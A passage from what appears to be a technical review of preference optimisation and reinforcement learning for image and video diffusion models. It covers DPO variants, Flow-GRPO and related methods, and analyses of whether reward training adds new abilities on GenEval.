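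After three rounds, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.233 on ImageReward, compared with 0.206 for Diffusion-DPO on the full dataset, though its PickScore was slightly lower (21.00 against 21.07). When the researchers left out the human pairs in the second round, PickScore fell below its first-round level and images from different random seeds began to look alike. More human data still helped, as two rounds of self-labelling raised ImageReward to 0.430 when training started from the full dataset instead. The model seems to generalize the preferences in its human data to new prompts rather than learn new preferences.

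Another approach uses real photographs as the preferred examples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that if both generated images in a pair are flawed, the label doesn't show what a good one would look like. They take professional photographs and have an older model repaint the most eye-catching region of each, usually badly. The repainted copy serves as the rejected image.

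Real photographs can be very different from anything the generator would produce, which makes DPO unstable, so Chen and colleagues first move the model closer to the photographs using the method of Wu, Ruan and colleagues. That method lowers the error on good examples and pushes the model away from its own recent samples, with a limit on how far the gap can grow. It needs no rejected images from annotators. Using 512 constructed pairs in the second stage, Chen and colleagues report automatic scores comparable to those of ordinary preference training. They also report further gains from applying their method to models that had already had such training.

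### What changes for video

In video, one label has to cover several seconds of footage. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) noticed in *DenseDPO* that annotators often prefer a nearly still clip without flaws to a lively one with a distorted limb. Training on such choices teaches the model to generate videos with less motion. On 419 prompts about human action, training with plain DPO lowered the measured amount of motion from 83.7 to 72.6.

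DenseDPO makes each pair by mixing a real clip with two different samples of noise, up to a noise level between 0.65 and 0.8, and having the model denoise both. Both copies skip the early denoising steps, which settle the overall motion, so the two results move alike and differ mainly in detail. Annotators then compare the clips second by second. In over 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment, which a single label for the whole pair would not record. The DenseDPO loss multiplies each segment's label by that segment's difference in error change and sums the results before applying σ.

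The table shows scores from the VisionReward model on 128 prompts with difficult motion.

| Training | Labelled pairs | Text alignment | Visual quality | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.680 |
| DPO, independent clips | 30,000 | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.535 |
| DPO, matched clips | 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.652 |
| DenseDPO | 10,000 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.680 |
| DenseDPO, labels from GPT o3 | 55,000, by machine | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.672 |

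People who compared clips from DenseDPO and plain DPO also saw clearly more motion in DenseDPO's clips and about equal quality otherwise. Using short segments also brings machine labels closer to human choices. GPT o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, matched human choices on 53% of five-second clips when it labelled them whole, and on 71% when it labelled each second separately and took a majority vote. Label accuracy mattered more than the number of labels. Flipping 40% of the labels cut the visual quality score from 0.376 to 0.250, while halving the number of labels cut it only to 0.305.

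By contrast, Du and colleagues looked for pairs with an obvious difference. Their annotators needed about ten days to label 9,788 pairs of generated clips, and only 10.9% of these had a clear winner that was also of high quality. So they took 996 real clips as winners and paired them with versions from five video generators, which gave 4,932 pairs without any labelling. They matched resolution, frame rate and length, since mismatched formats can make training collapse. Annotators preferred the resulting model to one trained on the same number of hand-labelled pairs by 44% to 19%. Adding the hand-labelled pairs to the real-clip pairs doubled the data but made the results worse.

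The two teams disagree about what makes a useful pair. Similar clips isolate the flaw that training should remove, but Wu, Kag and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs can push the model away from realistic video. Similar answers caused comparable trouble in language models. In their video results, labeling each second of the clips offset this problem. Pairs with a large gap between the clips avoid it, but the model can separate them quickly, and Du and colleagues needed the supervised term to keep training stable.

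DPO is also hard to fit in memory because it keeps a frozen reference model alongside the one in training and processes two clips at a time. Du and colleagues estimate that the models and training state alone take about 130 GB for the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, more than one 80 GB processor can hold. They divided these among eight processors, split clips along the time axis and moved frozen parts out of memory when idle, which let them train on pairs of 200-frame clips at 720 × 1280 pixels.

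### Better data or a better loss

Many pairs in the usual datasets contradict each other. Li, Wu and colleagues scored Pick-a-Pic v2 with five reward models and found that all five favored the same image in only 21% of pairs. One picture may be prettier while the other follows the prompt. Complex Preference Optimization, a method from January 2026, replaces the single overall preference with criteria from experts, so a label can record that one picture has better composition and the other has better hands.

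Li, Wu and colleagues instead tried a new loss and a new dataset. Their loss, Poly-DPO, adds α(1 − p) to the usual DPO loss, where p is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. Plain DPO puts the most weight on pairs where p is low, which in a noisy dataset are often mislabelled. With α = 8, Poly-DPO puts the most weight on pairs with p near 0.5. The weight is 2.5 at p = 0.5, compared with 1.6 at p = 0.1 and 0.8 at p = 0.9. This setting worked best on Pick-a-Pic v2, and Poly-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score to 49.9%, compared with 43.0% for Diffusion-DPO.

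The new dataset, ViPO, has 1 million image pairs and 300,000 video pairs, although the paper's comparison of datasets lists 30,000 for video. Its images and clips come from recent generators, and multimodal models labelled them in separate categories such as composition, text rendering and motion quality. On the image pairs, the best α was about zero, which makes Poly-DPO equivalent to plain DPO. The researchers conclude that sophisticated losses become unnecessary when the data are good enough.

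ViPO's experiment supports a narrower claim. It varied one extra term, which reweights pairs by confidence, on one small image model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images. Reg-DPO adds this kind of supervised training to stabilize the loss, so ViPO's results do not show that plain DPO is safe without such training.

The supervised stage also accounts for much of the improvement. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.80, and preference training added only 0.03. Preference training mattered more for text in images, where it raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70. With FLUX.1-dev, another open image model, supervised training lowered text accuracy from 0.49 to 0.21, and preference training then raised it to 0.69.

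The case is weaker still for video. Preference training on ViPO improved most scores of a small Wan2.1 model and raised its score for plausible motion from 43.7 to 47.7. But when 18 people checked a sample of the labels, the labelling model agreed with the majority on 84% of image pairs and only 55% of pairs about motion quality. Individual annotators agreed with the majority on 67% of those motion pairs. More pairs labelled this way would mostly add noise about motion, which video models most need to improve.

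## Reinforcement learning through the denoising steps

DPO learns from pairs that annotators or judge models have already compared. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes new images during training, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring images more likely. The training signal therefore reflects the generator's current mistakes. But the standard algorithms rely on the probability of each output, which a flow-matching model does not output directly.

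### Denoising as a series of decisions

In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues avoided this problem with DDPO, which treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the state consists of the current noisy image, the prompt and the time t. The action is the next, slightly less noisy image, and the policy is the model's probability of producing it. The reward is zero until the last step, when a reward model scores the finished image.

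Training then needs only the probabilities of single steps. The diffusion samplers of the time added random noise at each step, so each step followed a Gaussian distribution and its probability was easy to compute. DPOK, by Ying Fan and colleagues, used the same idea in the same year.

Neither method scaled well. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both became unstable on datasets of more than about 100 prompts, and that DDPO's objective always diverged when applied to flow-matching models. The paper also notes that DDPO compares rewards across all prompts, so an average image for an easy prompt can outrank an excellent image for a hard one.

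### Making a deterministic sampler random

A further difficulty with flow matching is that once the sampler has drawn its starting noise, every later step has only one possible outcome. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) explains that this blocks reinforcement learning because step probabilities then take a lot of computation, and the model never tries anything different when it starts from the same noise.

Flow-GRPO therefore uses a random sampler that preserves the marginals, the distributions of noisy images at each time t. Individual paths change, but the finished images still come from the same distribution, and the network needs no retraining to use this sampler.

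If the sampler added noise of strength σ at each step without correcting for it, the noisy images would spread out too far. A small push toward more probable images can cancel this spread. The push follows the score, which is the gradient of log p_t(x_t). By the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under drift and noise, the cancellation is exact when the push is σ²/2 times the score.

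The network already supplies the score. With the straight-line mixture x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1, the quantity n = x_t + (1 − t) v is the model's estimate of the noise x_1, and the score equals −n/t. The new sampling step is

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δv − Δ(σ²/2t) n + σ√Δ ε

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. Compared with the ordinary step, this one removes a little more of the old noise and puts new noise in its place. Liu and colleagues set σ = a√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7, so the randomness is strongest early on, when the layout of the picture settles. With a = 0.1 the model explored too little and learned slowly, while with far too much noise the images were so poor that every reward was zero.

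For example, when t = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, σ is 0.7. The step removes an extra 0.049 times the estimated noise and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. Even if the estimate is perfect, the total noise afterwards is 0.415 instead of the correct 0.4. The random and deterministic samplers match exactly only in the limit of very small steps. In Liu and colleagues' examples, pictures from 40 random steps look like those from 40 deterministic steps, but pictures from 10 random steps have shifted colors and blurred details.

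Each step now samples from a Gaussian with mean μ, given by the first three terms of the formula, and fixed variance σ²Δ. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a step is −‖x_{t−Δ} − μ‖² / (2σ²Δ). To make a successful step more likely, training moves μ toward the image x_{t−Δ} that the sampler drew. The network gradually learns to produce changes that first occurred by chance.

The network controls only the mean, μ. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) points out that a flow model therefore cannot widen its search on prompts where every attempt fails. A language model can, because its network also determines how random its choices are.

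### Comparing images within a group

Flow-GRPO generates 24 images for each prompt and scores them all. Each image's advantage measures how much better it is than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The same advantage applies to every denoising step that led to the image. The table shows the calculation for three groups of four images. The last column divides by the standard deviation of all twelve rewards instead, as if the three groups made up one training batch.

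| Rewards | Advantages, scaled within the group | Advantages, scaled by the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 2.32, −0.77, −0.77, −0.77 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.501, 0.500, 0.500, 0.499 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.003, 0, 0, −0.003 |

In the first group, training strongly favors the single success. The second group gives no signal because no image did better than the others, and the same would happen if all four images succeeded. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) In the third group, scaling within the group makes a trivial difference, possibly just a reward model error, influence training almost as strongly as the difference between success and failure.

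Scaling by the batch avoids this amplification. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) note in *CANDOR* that Flow-GRPO's code scales by the batch, although the formula in the Flow-GRPO paper uses the group. But with batch scaling, a prompt whose rewards vary only slightly has little influence on training, even when the differences are real.

Because advantages depend only on comparisons within a group, a useful reward has to rank images made for the same prompt. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) added noise to the generator's finished images and rewarded those it could denoise accurately, without using an outside judge. They reported better composition and text. Lee and colleagues found that, within a group, this score ranked a correct image above an incorrect one only 48% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. The score mostly favored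 simple images, which are easy to denoise whatever the prompt.

Lee and colleagues instead reward an image when the prompt helps the model denoise it. This score ranked 60% to 63% of pairs correctly. It raised text accuracy from 0.63 to 0.70 when used as Flow-GRPO's only reward, so a reward that often misranks pairs can still improve a model.

### Limiting each update

Two further parts of the objective keep the model from changing too fast or too far. For each image and step, Flow-GRPO maximizes

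min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β · KL

Here ρ is the step's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that generated the image. It starts at 1 and changes as training reuses the same images for several updates. The objective stops rewarding increases in ρ above 1 + ε when the image has a positive advantage, and decreases below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. Xue and colleagues set ε to 0.0001 in DanceGRPO, so when the advantage is positive, raising a step's probability by more than 0.01% does not improve the objective further.

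The KL penalty limits the model's total departure from the reference model, whereas clipping limits only the change from one batch of images. At each denoising step, both models give a Gaussian with the same variance, so the divergence is ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²Δ). This is a weighted squared difference between the two models' velocities and takes one extra network pass to compute. The sum over all steps penalizes divergence between whole paths, as Diffusion-DPO does.

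### Results of Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards: GenEval's object checks, the accuracy of text in the image, and PickScore. The table also shows a separate model's rating of technical image quality on a varied set of prompts. This rating was 4.07 before training.

| Reward | Score before training | Score without KL | Score with KL | Image quality without KL | Image quality with KL |
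|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The KL penalty barely reduced the final reward, though it made training take longer. Without the penalty, the GenEval model met its prompts just as often but produced much worse pictures, while the PickScore model kept its image quality but produced nearly identical pictures from different random seeds. Later methods aimed at such reward hacking include Pref-GRPO, GRPO-Guard, GARDO and DDRL.

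The largest gain on GenEval was in positioning objects relative to each other, where the score rose from 0.24 to 0.99. The counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95. The same detector supplied both the reward and the test score, so part of the improvement could be specific to that detector, but other tests suggest that much of it is real. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though the texture score fell slightly. Zhang and Liu find that the GenEval gain comes partly from more reliable use of existing abilities and partly from abilities the original model lacked.

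These remain soft constraints. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model produced the right number on 48% of prompts for five or six objects, up from 13%, but still got the count wrong more than half the time.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reward-weighted training, using groups of the same size. Flow-GRPO scored much higher than the other methods on both PickScore and GenEval. The second-best method was an online form of DPO, which paired the best and worst images in each group and regularly updated the model that generated them. Online DPO outperformed DPO trained on images from a fixed model, so part of the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from training on fresh samples.

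Generating those samples takes much of the computing time. Flow-GRPO uses 10 denoising steps in training instead of the 40 in normal use, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images are visibly worse, but training relies only on how the images in a group compare with one another. Cutting the number of steps to five gave no consistent further speedup and sometimes slowed learning.

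### Choosing which steps to train

In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers that have built on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. Many of these papers change which denoising steps are trained or how much credit each step gets.

DanceGRPO appeared at about the same time as Flow-GRPO and converts the sampler in a similar way, but Xue and colleagues also applied it to older diffusion models and to video. They train on a random 60% of the denoising steps. The noisiest 30% contribute the most, but training on those alone gave worse results, probably because the model wasn't trained on the steps that finish details. They leave out the KL penalty by default because they saw little difference without it. Liu and colleagues' results suggest this is risky, and in Xue and colleagues' own examples, different seeds produce similar images after training.

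All samples in a DanceGRPO group also start from the same noise, so they differ only in the randomness added during denoising. With separate starting noise, video training became unstable and the model exploited the reward. Kim and Cho chose separate starting noise for images because it gives more exploration. The best choice may depend on the medium or the reward.

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) restricts both randomness and training to a short window of denoising steps. The sampler is deterministic outside the window. During training, the window slides from the noisiest steps toward the cleanest, so the model works on layout first and details later. Training took nearly 50% less time than with DanceGRPO. MixGRPO raised FLUX's ImageReward score from 1.088 to 1.629, while DanceGRPO raised it to 1.436.

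A faster version of MixGRPO takes fewer, larger steps after the window, which cuts training time by 71%. Doing the same before the window damaged the images because the randomness that followed amplified the errors.

### Crediting individual steps

In Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, every step that leads to a good picture gets the same credit, even one that made the picture worse. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures each step's own contribution. It uses the deterministic sampler to finish the noisy images from before and after the step, then scores both results. The step's reward is the change in score.

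Suppose the finished versions score 0.50 at the start and 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 after each of the four steps. The step rewards are −0.05, +0.10, +0.05 and +0.10. Their sum, 0.20, is how much the random path improved on the deterministic picture from the same starting noise. If 0.70 is above the group's average, Flow-GRPO would encourage all four steps, including the first, which lowered the score.

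Deng and colleagues also found that, with Flow-GRPO's noise setting, nearly all late steps lowered the score. They therefore adjust the noise separately at each step so that the score sometimes rises and sometimes falls, and the model can learn from the difference.

In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of step reward for their method, TP-GRPO. They argue that this reward undervalues steps that change the direction of later scores. In the example, the second step turns a decline into a lasting rise. TP-GRPO identifies such turning points from the signs of the score changes and also credits them with the cumulative later change. A step that starts a lasting decline therefore gets a larger penalty.

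Both methods reportedly outperform Flow-GRPO, but the extra scores take more computation. With 10 steps, finishing every intermediate image in full requires up to 55 network evaluations beyond the 10 that produce the picture. The estimate is also imperfect because Tong and colleagues treat the deterministic result as a kind of average over the possible random ones, and its score may not equal their average score. Still, the deterministic result is a clean picture, which a reward model can judge more reliably than a blurry denoised estimate.

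### Training on noised images instead of sampling steps

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid step probabilities altogether. They object that GRPO-style methods tie training to random samplers, which are less accurate than deterministic ones. Optimizing only the sampling steps can also break the link between the model and the noising process it originally learned to reverse. DiffusionNFT instead turns the reward into a variant of ordinary flow-matching training:

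1. Generate a group of images for a prompt with any sampler, and keep only the finished pictures.
2. Convert each reward into a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average for the group.
3. Add random noise to each picture, as in ordinary training. The correct velocity is u = x_1 − x_0.
4. Train the model on the loss below, then slowly update the model that generates the images.

The loss is

r ‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − u‖²

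with v⁺ = v_old + b(v − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − b(v − v_old). Here v is the output of the model in training, v_old is the output of the model that generated the images, and b is a setting of 1 or 0.1. The two velocities v⁺ and v⁻ are mirror images of each other around v_old.

A one-number example with b = 1 and v_old = 0 shows the effect. A good image with r = 1 and u = 1 gives the loss (v − 1)², which pulls v toward 1. A bad image with r = 0 and u = −1 gives the loss (1 − v)², which also pulls v toward 1, away from the bad image. For an average image with r = 0.5, the loss is lowest at v = 0, the old value, so training leaves v unchanged.

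Training on good images alone made the reward collapse almost immediately, although the same approach works well in language models. Replacing the image-generating model after every update also led to collapse.

On GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 within about 1,000 training iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster. Its GenEval score started at 0.24, but the rise to 0.98 overstates the improvement because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the model already scored 0.63 before this training. DiffusionNFT beat the guided model without guidance, and omitting guidance saves a network pass at every sampling step.

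In a longer run, Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five rewards in stages. It reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy, and also improved on three preference and aesthetic scores not used in training. The loss compares the model only with a recent version of itself, so unlike Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, it does not keep the model close to the original over many rounds. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over an interval instead of the velocity at a single moment.

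### Following the reward's gradient

All these methods use only each picture's score. If the reward model is a neural network, training can also use its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. ReFL, introduced with ImageReward in 2023, and DRaFT, introduced by Kevin Clark and colleagues the same year, carry this gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights.

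Xue and colleagues compared several approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training separately on two rewards:

| Method | HPSv2.1 score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| Online DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

ReFL performed nearly as well as DanceGRPO, so reward gradients are an effective signal when they are available. Rewards that count detected boxes or compare spelling don't provide them, because a small change to the pixels usually leaves the score unchanged.

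Long sampling runs are another problem. Backpropagating through the sampler multiplies the effects of all the steps, so if each of 40 steps amplified a change by 20%, the gradient would grow almost 1,500-fold. According to Zheng and colleagues, memory use and exploding gradients restrict these methods to the low-noise steps. The methods can therefore refine details but have little influence on the layout. Xue and colleagues add that the memory demands are especially hard to meet for video.

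### Token-based image models

Generators that produce visual tokens, such as Janus-Pro, don't need these adaptations because their sampling is already random and the network gives the exact probability of every token. The text version of GRPO therefore works almost unchanged, with tokens in place of denoising steps. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes several systems of this kind. One of them, T2I-R1, uses GRPO to train a model to generate both a written plan for the image and the image tokens.

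Visual tokens still behave differently from words. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) describes STAGE, a method that addresses contradictory gradients and unstable randomness when GRPO trains on visual tokens. One plausible source of contradiction is a token, such as one for a patch of blue sky, that appears in both a good and a bad picture. GRPO raises the token's probability because of the good picture and lowers it because of the bad one, even though the sky affected neither score.

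### The cost for video

Sampling takes far more computation for video than for images. With DanceGRPO's settings for HunyuanVideo, an open video model, each round of training covers 32 prompts with 12 clips each and 25 denoising steps per clip. That requires 9,600 passes through a large network, plus decoding and scoring 384 clips, before any learning takes place. Xue and colleagues used 64 H800 processors for text-to-video training, compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion, and kept the clips to 480 × 480 pixels. Training on single images would take less computation, but they found that it did not carry over well to video.

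Xue and colleagues used VideoReward's scores as the reward and raised visual quality from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85. They call the motion gain a 181% improvement, but the percentage means little because the scores have no natural zero point. Human artists' preference for the trained model's clips is better evidence. The researchers left out VideoReward's text-alignment score because it was unstable, so this training did not directly reward clips for following the prompt.

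*TeleBoost* (2026) describes an industrial pipeline designed around these costs. It uses the main training methods in sequence, so that the expensive sampling starts from a model that already works reasonably well:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions about events and camera movement. It gives extra weight to clips in which objects or backgrounds lose their shape, and it uses real and simulated footage of fluids to improve motion.
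2. GRPO then improves measurable qualities such as sharpness, smooth motion and agreement with the prompt.
3. DPO on human preferences comes last, for overall judgments that are hard to express as a reward.

The GRPO stage has several additions for video. One replaces the single score per clip with a map of where and when the clip succeeded or failed, since a hand may be deformed for only a few frames. Another, which *Learning What to Trust* presents in detail, gives less weight to prompts whose reward seems unreliable. A third changes the rewards during training, because a reward that has become easy to satisfy no longer separates good clips from better ones.

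## Whether reward training adds abilities or selects among existing ones

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Training may have taught the model to draw things it could not draw before, or it may only have made the model draw correctly more often what it already got right on some tries. In the second case, a user could get much the same result by generating several images with the original model and keeping the best.

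Researchers had already debated this question for language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models solve more problems than the original models when both get a few tries at each, but fewer when both get many. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines problems that the original model solved only sometimes, and concludes that the trained model more reliably uses a step the original already had. Zhang and Liu tested Flow-GRPO's public image models and found that the answer depends on the skill.

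### How GenEval scores an image

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts to test six skills: drawing one object, two objects, a given number of objects, an object of a given color, two objects in a given position, and two objects of different colors. The last skill is called attribute binding because the model must attach each color to the right object.

A program checks positions by comparing the centers of the object detector's boxes. CLIP identifies the colors after software replaces the background with grey. An image passes only if every requested element is correct. In 2023 these results matched human judgments 83% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

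Outside the counting prompts, the official rule accepts extra objects, so a picture with three cups passes a prompt for one. Zhang and Liu required the exact number, which Flow-GRPO's training also requires for the full reward. Under this stricter rule, the original model scores 0.51 and the trained model 0.91, compared with 0.64 and 0.94 under the official rule for the same images. The strict rule shows a larger gain because 13% of the original model's images contain extra objects, compared with under 3% of the trained model's.

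### Counting correct images over many tries

None of the 553 prompts was in Flow-GRPO's training set. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images per prompt with each model, using the same 32 random seeds, so both models started from the same noise. They then calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct. If m of n images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

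where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 4 of the 32 images are correct. Then pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@8 is 0.70. Averaged over prompts, pass@32 is the share of prompts that the model solved at least once, also called its coverage. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same measure to detect when a faster version of a diffusion model produces a narrower range of images.

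The last column of the table gives the number of images the original model needs to match one image from the trained model.

| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@1 | Trained, pass@32 | Original images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
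| Colors | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | More than 128 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

On the first four skills, one image from the trained model does as well as 4 to 10 from the original, and coverage, the share of prompts solved at least once, barely changes. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening. However, the original model had already solved 347 of these 353 prompts at least once, so training had almost no room to add an ability. The trained model solved three of the remaining six, including "a carrot and a couch", which went from 0 correct images out of 32 to 31.

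The position prompts show a different pattern, which Zhang and Liu call unlocking. The original model failed all 32 tries on 31 of the 100 prompts, and the trained model solved those 31 prompts 93% of the time. For "a dog right of a tie", the original model usually drew a dog wearing a tie.

Zhang and Liu generated 128 images per position prompt with the original model, because a model that fails 32 times may still succeed with more attempts. It solved 20 of the 31 prompts at least once, but its average success rate across all 31 was 1.4%. When it drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 5% of the time, compared with 98% for the trained model.

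Attribute binding is a mixed case. One image from the trained model does as well as eight from the original, as in sharpening, but coverage also rises from 0.90 to 0.98. The trained model solved nine of the ten previously unsolved prompts, though its average success rate across the ten was only 24%. The classification depends on the scoring rule, since six of the ten prompts had failed only because of extra objects. Under the official rule, attribute binding counts as sharpening.

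The checkpoint trained to render text also shows both patterns. Its success rate rose from 19% to 64%, which the original model matched when given 12 tries. But the trained checkpoint rendered 37 of the 42 phrases that the original never got right, and coverage rose most for the longest phrases.

### How training can reach prompts that always fail

Flow-GRPO learns by comparing images made for the same prompt, so it can't learn an all-or-nothing condition such as "left of" from a group with no successes. If a prompt has a 10% success rate, a group of 24 images contains no success with probability 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. At a success rate of 1.4%, this probability rises to about 71%.

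The training reward gives partial credit. On a position prompt, an image gets 1 if both objects are correctly placed, 0.75 if both appear but in the wrong arrangement, and 1/3 if one is missing. When no image in a group has the correct arrangement, training can still encourage the model to draw both objects, but not to put them in the right places.

Zhang and Liu suggest that the model can learn from other prompts what a given prompt doesn't teach it, because all prompts use the same network weights. If the model generally makes little use of position words, an update that corrects this for a cup and a bowl may also help with a dog and a tie. Conditions were favorable for this, since 16% of the original model's images for position prompts were correct and such prompts made up 41% of the training samples.

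The success rates after training fit this explanation. The trained model succeeded 93% of the time on position prompts that the original model had never solved, and 95% of the time on those the original had solved 9 to 16 times out of 32. For the other five skills, the corresponding rates were 31% and 93%, so success after training depended heavily on success before it.

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested the same trained model on 398 new prompts and reached a similar conclusion with a different method. If training only reweighted the original model's images, as the tilted distribution does, a reward of 1 for correct images and 0 for the rest would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied widely between prompts. A sixfold increase would raise a 60% success rate to 90%, but a 1.4%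 rate only to about 8%, far below the 93% that Zhang and Liu measured.

Bhatnagar also switched models partway through denoising on 33 prompts where training had produced large gains. When the trained model took the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model finished, 89% of the improvement remained, compared with 30% in the reverse order. Since the early steps settle the layout, this supports the view that training mainly changed where objects go.

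To see how a new ability spreads, Zhang and Liu trained their own model on position prompts that used only 60 of GenEval's 80 object types. After 26,000 training images, the model had improved only as much as one or two extra tries would have improved its results, and it still almost never solved the previously unsolved prompts. After 78,000 images, it solved these prompts 45% of the time if training had included both objects, but only 13% of the time if at least one object was new. Whether the exact prompt had appeared in training made no measurable difference.

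The model therefore seems to have learned to place familiar objects first, with the ability then spreading slowly to others, rather than learning "left of" as a general rule that applied to every object at once. The evidence is limited to one training run, with 13 unsolved prompts in the first group and 33 in the second. Zhang and Liu also did not measure whether updates from different prompts push the weights in the same direction, so the evidence for the proposed mechanism is indirect.

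### A purple bear that the detector misses

GenEval sometimes rejects acceptable images. For "a purple bear", both the original model and the trained one draw a purple toy bear. GenEval's detector has separate categories for bears and teddy bears, so it rejects all 32 images from each model. Every image passed when Zhang and Liu rescored them as teddy bears, so this prompt counted as a missing ability only because of the detector's categories.

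A version trained without the KL penalty passed the test on all 32 tries by drawing the animal instead. It also gave every image the same pale background and did worse on some other prompts. Its success rate on "a white sandwich" was 3%, compared with 28% for the original model and 84% for the version trained with the penalty.

Detector errors are common enough to affect comparisons of whole models. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of images from eight generators and found that GenEval's score was too low by 7.4 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and by 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. In *EPIC* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked incorrect and judged 84% of them correct.

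These errors also favor the trained model. On prompts with objects the detector knows, Bhatnagar found that GenEval's checks passed 81% to 86% of the trained model's correct images, but only 56% to 70% of correct images selected from the original model's output. Part of the rise in GenEval score therefore probably comes from the trained model drawing objects in ways the detector recognizes more easily. Measuring the real improvement requires human judgments.

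### Generating more images instead of training

Zhang and Liu estimated how much of the gain from training a user could get by generating several images with the original model and letting GenEval's detector choose one. Eight images per prompt recover about 90% of the gain on the five skills other than position, but only 41% on position. A developer could therefore skip the training for those five skills and generate more images per request, but a reasonable number of extra images would not match the gain from training on position.

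Bhatnagar's human checks support this division. When the prompt didn't specify a position, a person found a correct picture among three images from the original model for 76.2% of prompts, and a single image from the trained model was correct for 75.9%. When the prompt specified a position, a person found a correct picture among eight images from the original model for only 52% of prompts, compared with 92% for a single image from the trained model. One person looked through the original model's images in sequence, which may have made that model look slightly better than it is, but the gap on position is too large for this to explain.

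An automatic selector gave a similar result. When a multimodal model chose the best of 16 images from the original model, people found its choice about as good as a single image from the trained model on prompts that didn't specify a position, but 37 to 39 points worse on prompts that did. Choosing from 16 images also takes about 16 times as much computing time per prompt as generating one. Bhatnagar estimates that the time saved by generating only one image would equal 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

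An ability that seems new after reward training may have already existed in the original model but produced very few successes. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that only the trained model solved in 128 tries. With 1,024 tries, the original model solved ten of them. Most of the other ten specified both a position and unusual colors, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

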